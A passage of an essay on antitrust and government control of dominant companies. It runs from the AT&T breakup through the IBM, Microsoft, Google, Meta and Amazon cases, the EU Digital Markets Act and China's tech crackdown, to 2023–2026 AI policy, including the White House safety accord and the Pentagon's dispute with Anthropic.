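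New technology is a more serious rival explanation. Computers were transforming telephone networks in these years, software became easier to patent in 1981, and the FCC had recently loosened its rules on data services. But when the researchers leave out software and data patents, the estimate falls only to 16.1%. In case Bell had patented in unusually promising fields, they also redefined telecommunications using the patents of foreign companies such as Ericsson, and got similar results. The effect was largest in the technologies most central to telephones.

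These checks cannot rule out the possibility that progress happened to speed up in 1982 in telephones alone, because of optical fibre, for example. But the earlier opening of the equipment and long-distance markets had not produced a comparable rise, and the same researchers found that oil patents also increased soon after the breakup of Standard Oil. The Bell breakup probably caused a good part of the increase, though perhaps not all.

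### Prices, and whether a breakup was necessary

The breakup had mixed results for telephone customers. Three years later, long-distance rates had fallen by 30% and local rates had risen by about $5 a month on average, according to a news report collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987). At those averages, a household making the same calls as before saved money only if it had been spending at least nearly $17 a month on long distance before the breakup. The Consumer Federation of America concluded that, for residential customers, the savings had not made up for the increases.

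Slides from a U.S. Department of Justice hearing present the case that the breakup was unnecessary. Long-distance rates fell faster in Canada and the European Union, which had no breakup. U.S. rates fell largely because the FCC reduced the fees that long-distance carriers paid for local connections. Mobile telephones later increased competition more than the breakup had. In *Costly Exercises in Futility* (2003), Robert Crandall, who also doubted the value of the Standard Oil breakup, extends this criticism to American breakups in general.

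Kauper thinks the American example encouraged European governments to open their own markets, so the European comparison is less damaging than it looks. He admits he doesn't know whether a strict order to connect competitors, together with a partial sale of Western Electric, would have worked as well. That approach would have been less disruptive, but it would have left regulators arguing with Bell's engineers about connections, as they had for years without much success.

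### The 1996 Act and the mergers

The settlement still needed enforcing after the breakup, so Greene spent twelve years keeping the local companies out of the businesses it barred them from. Kauper complains that Greene's rulings came to look more and more like regulation. Meanwhile, AT&T lost interest in the combination it had fought to keep. In September 1995 it announced that it would separate its equipment and computer businesses from its telephone service, a decision its lawyer said had nothing to do with antitrust (Rosenblum, in *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*).

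The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 ended the settlement's restrictions and Greene's authority over the industry. Congress hoped that telephone and cable companies would enter one another's markets, and it let local telephone companies enter new businesses if they opened their networks to competitors. The FCC made more than 100 rules and other decisions to carry out the Act. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won" anyway, and recommends that AI regulators watch who controls essential inputs, such as computing power, instead of trying to predict the technology.

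The regional companies soon began to merge:

- Bell Atlantic merged with its neighbour in New York and New England, then acquired another telephone company, GTE, and became Verizon in 2000. It later bought MCI.
- Southwestern Bell bought the regional companies for California and the Midwest. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself for $16 billion and took its name.
- The new AT&T then bought BellSouth, in a deal worth $67 billion.
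- U.S. West, the last of the seven, is now part of Lumen Technologies.

Two companies thus ended up with six of the seven pieces. Winston and Crandall (2006), in *The AT&T/BellSouth Merger*, saw no threat to competition in the last of these large deals, and Kauper calls the idea that AT&T had recreated itself specious. They have a point, because the new AT&T, though large, no longer owned the only way to reach most American homes. By then customers could choose a mobile or cable company instead of the local telephone line.

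## Computer and internet companies, from IBM to Google and Meta, 1969 to 2026

On 8 January 1982, the day AT&T agreed to break itself up, the US government abandoned a monopoly case against IBM that had lasted thirteen years. No American court has broken up a company for monopolization since. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court reversed the order. The government later won two cases against Google without getting a breakup in either, and in 2025 it lost one against Meta, the owner of Facebook. Any of these companies would have had to obey a breakup order, but the courts were reluctant to issue one, and the markets often changed before the courts ruled.

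### IBM

IBM supplied roughly 70% of general-purpose computers when the Justice Department sued it under section 2 of the Sherman Act on 17 January 1969, three days before President Lyndon Johnson left office. IBM leased most of its machines and included software and support in the rent, so companies that sold only software had to persuade customers to pay for something they already got from IBM at no extra charge.

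The trial began in 1975 and took about 700 days in court. Meanwhile smaller computers from companies such as Digital Equipment had become popular, and other manufacturers were selling machines that ran IBM's software. The government was trying to prove a monopoly in a market that had changed a great deal since 1969. The legal scholar Robert Bork called the case the antitrust division's Vietnam. William Baxter, who refused to drop the AT&T case, ended this one as "without merit".

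Another legal scholar, Tim Wu, argues that the suit restrained IBM anyway, because its executives behaved as if the government were watching them. In June 1969, five months after the suit began, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services, so independent software companies could compete with it on price. In 1981 its first personal computer used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, and IBM left both companies free to supply other manufacturers. Those manufacturers soon sold cheaper computers that ran the same programs.

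There were also business reasons for both decisions. Software was becoming expensive to produce, and IBM had been considering separate prices before the government sued, though it already knew that the Justice Department was investigating. The designers of the personal computer had about a year to finish it, and buying parts was faster than developing them. The lawsuit probably influenced the change in software pricing, because selling software and hardware at a single price was an obvious legal risk. There is less evidence that it influenced the decision to buy parts for the personal computer. If Wu is right, the length of the case was partly an advantage, because IBM had to be careful for thirteen years.

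### Microsoft

By the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most programs. Netscape's web browser threatened this position, since programs that ran inside a browser might one day work on any operating system. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows at no extra charge and stopped computer makers from removing it.

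The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and the other for its remaining software, including Office. The second company would have had a reason to make Office for rival operating systems.

A year later the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out the breakup because Jackson had not held a hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy and because the court had rejected some of his other conclusions. It also took the case away from him because he had secretly given interviews to reporters. The court added that a breakup requires clearer evidence than other remedies do that the illegal conduct created or preserved the monopoly, a requirement that became important in the Google search case.

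President George W. Bush's administration stopped seeking to break up Microsoft in September 2001 and settled two months later. Under the consent decree, computer makers could install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's, and Microsoft could not punish them for it. Microsoft also had to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows. A committee of three experts monitored compliance. The main terms were due to end in 2007, but Microsoft took so long to produce usable documentation that the last of them ran until 2011, long after Netscape had lost nearly all its users.

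Some people credit the case with making room for Google. In the early 2000s almost everyone reached Google through Internet Explorer, so Microsoft could have used the browser to steer people to its own search engine. Microsoft still had to worry about the antitrust authorities in 2007, when it agreed to change the search feature built into Windows Vista after Google complained. Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates said in 2019 that without the distraction of the lawsuit, people would be using Windows on their phones instead of Google's Android. But he has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that Google made a better product.

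Google was already very popular when the court approved the decree in November 2002, and Microsoft still relied on other companies' search technology. The decree did not deal with search engines. If the case helped Google, it was probably because Microsoft feared another lawsuit. That is hard to test because the evidence would be things Microsoft decided not to do.

### Google search and the AI chatbots

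The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over its deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers, including Apple, Mozilla and Samsung, to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on these deals in 2021. Few people change their default search engine, and the California Lawyers Association explains that the contracts closed off the main ways of reaching users and left rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo at a great disadvantage in scale. Scale matters because search engines are improved using data on what users click.

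Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts violated section 2. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and, if other measures failed, perhaps the Android operating system. He refused both on 2 September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) summarizes. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but let Google keep paying to be the default. In a later *Memorandum Opinion* about the details, he limited default contracts to one year.

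AI chatbots strongly influenced this decision. At the first trial, in 2023, no witness had called them a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedy hearings in 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to look for information. Mehta wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He acknowledged that no rival had yet taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) describes him as choosing to let the market work because chatbots "may yet prove to be game changers".

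Mehta had some evidence that the market was opening. Fortune (2025) reports that venture capitalists had treated search as a "no fly zone" when the case began but were now investing heavily in AI companies. Chrome also had little to do with the violation. Mehta said the government had "overreached" by seeking the sale of assets that Google had not used to impose its illegal restraints. His reasoning reflects the appeals court's rule in the Microsoft case.

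Mehta also tried to stop Google from repeating its strategy with AI. The ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's chatbot, Gemini, and AI companies can qualify for the shared data. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues that the remedies for search probably won't matter much, because new companies are unlikely to challenge Google by building a conventional search engine.

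The legal scholar Douglas Melamed was among those who agreed with Mehta that a breakup would have been wrong (*Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, 2025). Montoya, a critic of the ruling, thinks the opposite of what Mehta expected has happened since, as Google has used Gemini to strengthen its search engine (*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, 2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen 45% by September 2026, but investors were enthusiastic about AI generally, so the rise does not prove that the remedy was too weak.

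Mehta could have been wrong in either direction. If he had ordered the sale of Chrome and chatbots had then ended Google's dominance anyway, he would have disrupted a popular browser unnecessarily. If he relied on chatbots to compete with Google and it came to dominate them too, the next government would have to bring another case against an even stronger company. He compared his task to gazing into a crystal ball. Although courts have time to investigate a company's past conduct, they have to predict how the market will change over several years when they choose a remedy.

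Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing Google to share advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to reverse the monopoly verdict, arguing that it succeeded by competing on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

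### Google advertising

Google's other case concerns advertisements on news sites and other websites. When someone opens a page, software called a publisher ad server offers the empty space to an ad exchange, where advertisers' software bids for it in a fraction of a second. Google owned the leading ad server, the leading exchange and a very popular tool for buying ads. For years, Google's exchange could see the best competing offer before it bid. If a rival offered $2.00, Google could win with $2.01, even if its advertiser would have paid $3.00, and the publisher lost most of the difference.

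The government sued in January 2023. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies and had illegally tied its exchange to its ad server. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both, and she refused in September 2026. Montoya lists her reasons:

- A breakup would be complicated and a great deal of work for Google.
- Orders to share data and connect with rivals would serve the same purpose.
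- Courts do not normally order a sale in cases about tying.
- The government had not found a committed buyer for the exchange.
- AI might threaten the stability and growth of this kind of advertising.

The lack of a buyer seems the weakest of these reasons. Interested companies testified, but said they could not commit before examining the business. A separation also does not always need a buyer. Standard Oil and AT&T gave the new companies' shares to their own stockholders. The complexity was a better reason. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) cites Google's estimate that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second.

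For the next six years, Google must connect its exchange and ad server to competing products, and its buying tool must not favour its own exchange. The government had asked for fifteen years. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this "substantial relief" and says Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying. The threat of a breakup may have led Google to offer some of them.

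A court-appointed monitor will have to check whether Google complies. The government's lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect". They also presented evidence that Google had replaced old unfair policies with new ones and disobeyed orders in other countries. The Federal Communications Commission had much the same problem with the Bell System. Brinkema answered the government that judges do not break up companies to be certain they will obey the law.

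The European Commission reached a different conclusion about the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and took the view that only selling part of the business would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Google has appealed in the American case (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*), and publishers are suing it separately for damages.

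### Meta and Amazon

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed both purchases and let them go ahead. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, citing a 2008 email in which Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

The FTC said that Facebook, later renamed Meta, had a monopoly of "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Its main remaining competitor in that market was Snapchat. But by the trial in 2025, people mostly used Facebook and Instagram to watch videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. When India banned TikTok in 2020, many of its users switched to Meta's apps, which suggests that the apps were substitutes. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, holding that the FTC had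 to prove that Meta had a monopoly now, regardless of whether it had one in the past.

Under that rule, a company benefits from delay whenever its market is changing quickly. But the changes at Meta were real, and a breakup would have made little sense if TikTok had already ended the monopoly. The FTC has appealed and asked the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)). Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). These figures partly reflect Meta's own choices, because it designs the feeds.

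The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, for example by making their products harder to find. If a seller has to pay Amazon high fees and cannot charge less elsewhere, shoppers may pay more even if they never use Amazon. The trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, reports that sellers think the company's fees and policies have worsened since the FTC sued. The government has also sued Apple, but that case has not yet gone to trial.

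### Rules in advance

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest internet companies without requiring regulators to prove first that a company has abused a monopoly. The European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper", mainly based on its size and number of users, and the company must then follow a list of rules. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above similar ones from competitors. The 1935 American law on electric holding companies worked similarly.

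The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in 2025. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results, and for stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its app store. According to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026), this was the largest penalty so far on a single company under the Act. The fine was worth about $1.02 billion, roughly one day's revenue for Alphabet.

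A fine that small might not make Google change a profitable practice. But the Commission also gave Google 60 days to comply, after which it can charge up to 5% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, so Google could not continue the practice by paying the fine once. With annual turnover of about $400 billion, the daily penalty could reach $55 million, and at that rate the total would exceed the original fine in less than three weeks.

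Google says it has shown that removing its richer search results reduced bookings and cost the affected countries tourism revenue, and that opening up its app store could expose users to more risk (Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*). These are reasonable concerns, but Google also profits from showing those results and from restricting its app store.

Enforcement under the Act has been faster than under older European antitrust law. The Commission opened its investigation of Google under the Act in March 2024 and fined it 28 months later. Under the older law, it fined Google over Android in 2018, and the EU's highest court did not reject Google's final appeal until July 2026. The companies have also looked for help from Washington. President Donald Trump threatened in 2025 to retaliate against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Euronews' *Brussels slaps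 €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that new US tariffs were looming when the Commission imposed the Google fine. The Commission went ahead anyway, unlike the weaker governments that foreign oil and fruit companies had faced.

### China's crackdown

In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. His payments company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities stopped the sale.

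Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant. It arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would take most of the losses if borrowers failed to pay. But the regulators had known this for some time, and many people thought the speech had provoked them.

China's antitrust agency opened an investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020. Less than four months later it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the penalty without going to court. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, apparently against the wishes of regulators concerned about its data. Within days the authorities ordered app stores to remove its app, which cut it off from new customers. A year later they fined it about 8 billion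 yuan.

| Company | Government begins | First remedy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None | Government dropped the case in 1982 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | June 2000, reversed in 2001 | Conduct remedy ended in 2011 |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | Conduct remedy, under appeal |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | Conduct remedy, under appeal |
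| Meta | December 2020 | None | Meta won, FTC appealing |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None | Trial due in March 2027 |
| Alibaba | December 2020 | April 2021 | Case closed |
| Didi | July 2021 | Same week | Case closed, app restored in 2023 |

Chinese regulators could act this quickly because companies had no realistic way to resist. The legal scholar Angela Zhang has pointed out that businesses almost never challenge the antitrust agency in court. A company that did might win and then have to deal with the same officials for years. Alibaba and Didi also needed licences, app stores and customers in China, all of which the government could take away.

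The same freedom allowed the government to reverse course. In 2022, as the economy slowed, it began promising to support internet companies. In July 2023 it fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7 billion yuan and indicated that most of the problems were solved. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of leading entrepreneurs that included Ma. Alibaba's New York shares had lost about four-fifths of their value in the two years after October 2020, though the slowing economy and a worldwide fall in technology shares contributed.

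Merchants gained the freedom to sell on several sites. But no independent body had reviewed whether the penalties were fair, and other entrepreneurs had learned to avoid criticizing officials. China's campaign shows that a state can control very large technology companies in a few months, but it gave Chinese citizens no more control over the state.

### Whether antitrust has helped consumers

In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (2003), Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the American record and found little evidence that antitrust policy had done much for consumers directly or had deterred companies from restricting competition. In the famous monopolization cases, from Standard Oil to AT&T, they found no clear improvement in prices or output that would not have happened without the courts. They were also unconvinced by the evidence that price-fixing cases and blocked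 mergers had helped consumers. They suggested that monopolization cases take too long, that judges struggle to design good remedies, and that competition often weakens a monopoly sooner than the courts do.

The economist Jonathan Baker replied in the same journal, in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement*. He argued that lawsuits are a poor measure of a law that works mainly by deterrence, since a price-fixing agreement that nobody dares to make leaves no case to study. He looked instead at periods and industries in which companies had little to fear from antitrust law. For example, the National Industrial Recovery Act let American companies in the same industry coordinate from 1933 to 1935. He found that companies with this freedom often colluded or merged with their competitors and raised prices. Baker concluded that the benefits of enforcement far exceeded its costs.

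Both sides could be largely right, because Crandall and Winston mostly asked what changed after the government intervened, while Baker asked what would happen if it never did. Antitrust may be good at preventing cartels and harmful mergers but bad at restraining a company that is already dominant. That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to let AI companies grow first and restrain them later.

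Both also judged antitrust mainly by prices and output, which leave out other effects. Later patent studies of Standard Oil and AT&T suggest that breakups encouraged invention. Critics of Standard Oil and the electric holding companies worried about bribery and political influence as well as prices. A breakup that did not lower the price of kerosene could still have made a company less able to bribe legislators, though that is harder to measure.

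Breakups have become so rare that there is little new evidence about them. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three attempts to break up large technology companies, two against Google and one against Meta. The government proved its case in two of the three, so part of the difficulty was persuading judges that a breakup was the right remedy.

### The selection problem

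People mostly remember cases in which a government acted. A historian can easily find the court records of Standard Oil or AT&T, but there is no trial transcript for a company that bribed the officials who might have prosecuted it, or for one whose conduct nobody thought to question.

Suppose that over a century 40 companies become too powerful. The government acts against 10 of them and brings 6 under control. Competition weakens another 12, and the remaining 22 keep their power. Someone who studies only the 10 cases in which the government acted will find that it succeeded 60% of the time, although it brought only 15% of the 40 companies under control. Nobody knows the real numbers, because there is no agreed list of companies that ought to have faced action. The Meta and IBM cases are useful partly because they show what happened when the government lost or gave up, but it did act in both,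 so they don't show what happens when it never tries.

Governments also tend to sue a company when its power is most obvious, and that power may be near its peak. Standard Oil was losing market share before 1911, and IBM's customers had more alternatives by the time the government dropped its case. A lawsuit can therefore seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway. Comparisons with similar companies or technologies, such as those in the patent studies, reduce this problem but are possible in only a few cases.

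Deterrence creates an error in the other direction. If executives drop plans for illegal mergers after reading about Standard Oil, historians will probably not hear about them, and antitrust will look less effective than it was. Nobody can say with confidence which error is larger.

The record contains no case of the most serious failure, in which a company takes permanent control of the world or destroys it. This is only weak evidence that governments would prevent one, because after such a failure nobody would be able to write about how governments handle powerful companies.

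## Governments and AI companies, 2023 to December 2026

By December 2026 no government had broken up a company because of its AI work, set the price of a model, or taken over a developer. American courts had declined to break up Google and Meta, which both build AI, in cases about their older businesses. Governments had written some binding safety rules and obtained many promises from companies. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took the most forceful action against a single developer, and it did so as a customer. Early in 2026 it shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its models.

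| Means of control | Binding acts | Voluntary promises | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup | None | None | Separate owners for chips, cloud computing and models |
| Conduct rules | EU AI Act, California's law of 2025 | White House pledges of 2023 and accord of 2026 | Making the accord binding |
| Rate regulation | None | None | Utility-style rules on access and price |
| Public ownership | No company taken over | None | A 50% public stake, or equity "partnerships" |
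| Purchasing | Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | None | None |
| Export controls | American limits on chips, Chinese registration rule | None | China's list of 23 technologies |

### Rules and promises

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest AI models to tell the government about them and share safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. All of these measures regulate how companies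 behave, not who owns them or what they may charge.

The White House has mostly preferred voluntary promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies promised Biden that they would let outsiders test their models, among other things. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

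The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met Trump's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, but it faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

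The auditors are due to be hired a month before minimum standards for their work are agreed. The scheme resembles the way American public companies have their accounts checked, and Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a company that publishes false accounts can be sued or prosecuted, while no law backs the accord, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. AT&T's voluntary promises of 1913 did little to weaken its monopoly. The new deadlines do make it easy to see whether a company has kept its word, and Congress could later turn them into law.

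Governments have also controlled where AI technology can go. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In October 2026 China proposed its own controls in a draft list of 23 technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register in advance until a final version takes effect.

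American founders could escape a strict state charter by incorporating in a more lenient state. China's controls would make a similar escape harder for its AI companies, which could move their offices abroad but might not be able to take their models. A government can hardly avoid the exemption for public technology, since it cannot recall a model that people worldwide have already downloaded.

### Treating AI as a utility

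*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), is the most detailed plan for applying the older methods to AI. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications that people use. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application uses one of OpenAI's models, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. A few companies dominate chipmaking, and three (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) dominate cloud computing, although the new applications that appear every day make the industry look competitive.

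Narechania has also argued that machine learning has some features of a natural monopoly. A simplified example shows why it might. If a model costs $1 billion to train and 100 million people want to use it, one company can recover the cost by charging each person $10, while two companies that each train a model and split the customers have to charge $20. A single company has less of an advantage if most of the expense comes from running the model, because that cost grows with the number of users regardless of how many companies serve them.

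Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a company in one layer will overcharge the companies that depend on it, favour its own products, copy its customers' ideas or make it hard for them to leave. They also worry about a supply chain that depends on a single factory, and about the political influence that comes with so much wealth. They list several tools from the law of railroads and utilities:

- structural separation, which stops a company in one layer from owning a business in another
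- non-discrimination and open access, which require a company to serve rivals on the same terms as its own divisions
- rate regulation
- interoperability rules, which make products from different companies work together

They also suggest public options, meaning services that a government provides alongside private ones.

They want governments to make these rules in advance instead of relying on antitrust lawsuits. They answer the common complaint that AI changes too fast to regulate by arguing that the models change quickly but the structure of the supply chain does not, and that waiting lets the companies entrench themselves. The antitrust record mostly supports them on timing, since chatbots had already changed the market by the time the government got a remedy in the Google search case. Their opponents could use the same case to argue that a rule written in 2020 to control search engines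 might have missed chatbots. The claim that the structure is stable seems safer for chips and cloud computing, where a newcomer needs factories or data centres, than for models.

Rate regulation, which would let AI companies earn a set return on their capital, might lead them to overinvest, as electric companies did. The extra data centres could speed up the development that many people want to slow. Separation also has drawbacks, since a company that makes both chips and models can design each to suit the other.

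The proposal is also aimed mainly at economic and political power. Open access would let more companies build on a powerful model but would not limit what the model could do. More competition might even increase the pressure on developers to release models before testing them properly.

### Public stakes

In 2026 politicians in both American parties discussed public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50% of the large ones. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Lichtenberg attributes Trump's remarks partly to growing hostility towards AI companies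 among his supporters. The White House had repeatedly rebuffed Republican lawmakers who wanted to restrain the industry out of concern about job losses and risks to children.

Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalization. His paper, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He thinks markets discover which ideas work by letting companies try them, whereas a government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also sees a danger to free speech. He would prefer to address concerns about AI through taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

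Thierer treats very different arrangements as nearly the same. A small stake without votes would give officials much less influence than half the shares. But he is right that ownership would give the government a reason to favour some companies over others. It would also encourage the government to go easy on companies it owned. Suppose a safety rule would cost an AI company $4 billion a year in profit. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, the government would lose $840 million in tax. If it owned half the company, it would also lose half of the remaining $3.16 billion, for a total loss of $2.42 billion. Britain had the same conflict of interest with the East India Company and Anglo-Iranian.

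A public stake could still be a good way to share the profits of AI, but its value as a means of control depends on what the government wants the company to do. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may want fewer limits on a model than its developer does.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contracts allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. These facts and most of the history that follows come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of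 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

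On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

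Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

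Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. It gave more weight to the military's wartime needs than to what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

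The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and called the model a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. He objected that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it for permission to make exceptions to its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Even a well-meaning supplier could cause trouble if officers had to work out during an emergency what its contract allowed.

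Anthropic answered that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested every new version before using it. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from another company. Anthropic's lawyers argued that the government had gone much further than changing suppliers, in order to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI safety.

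On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She held that the 2010 law at issue, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, did not cover Anthropic and did not allow Hegseth to order a boycott by military contractors. The government's lawyers had already retreated on the boycott, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

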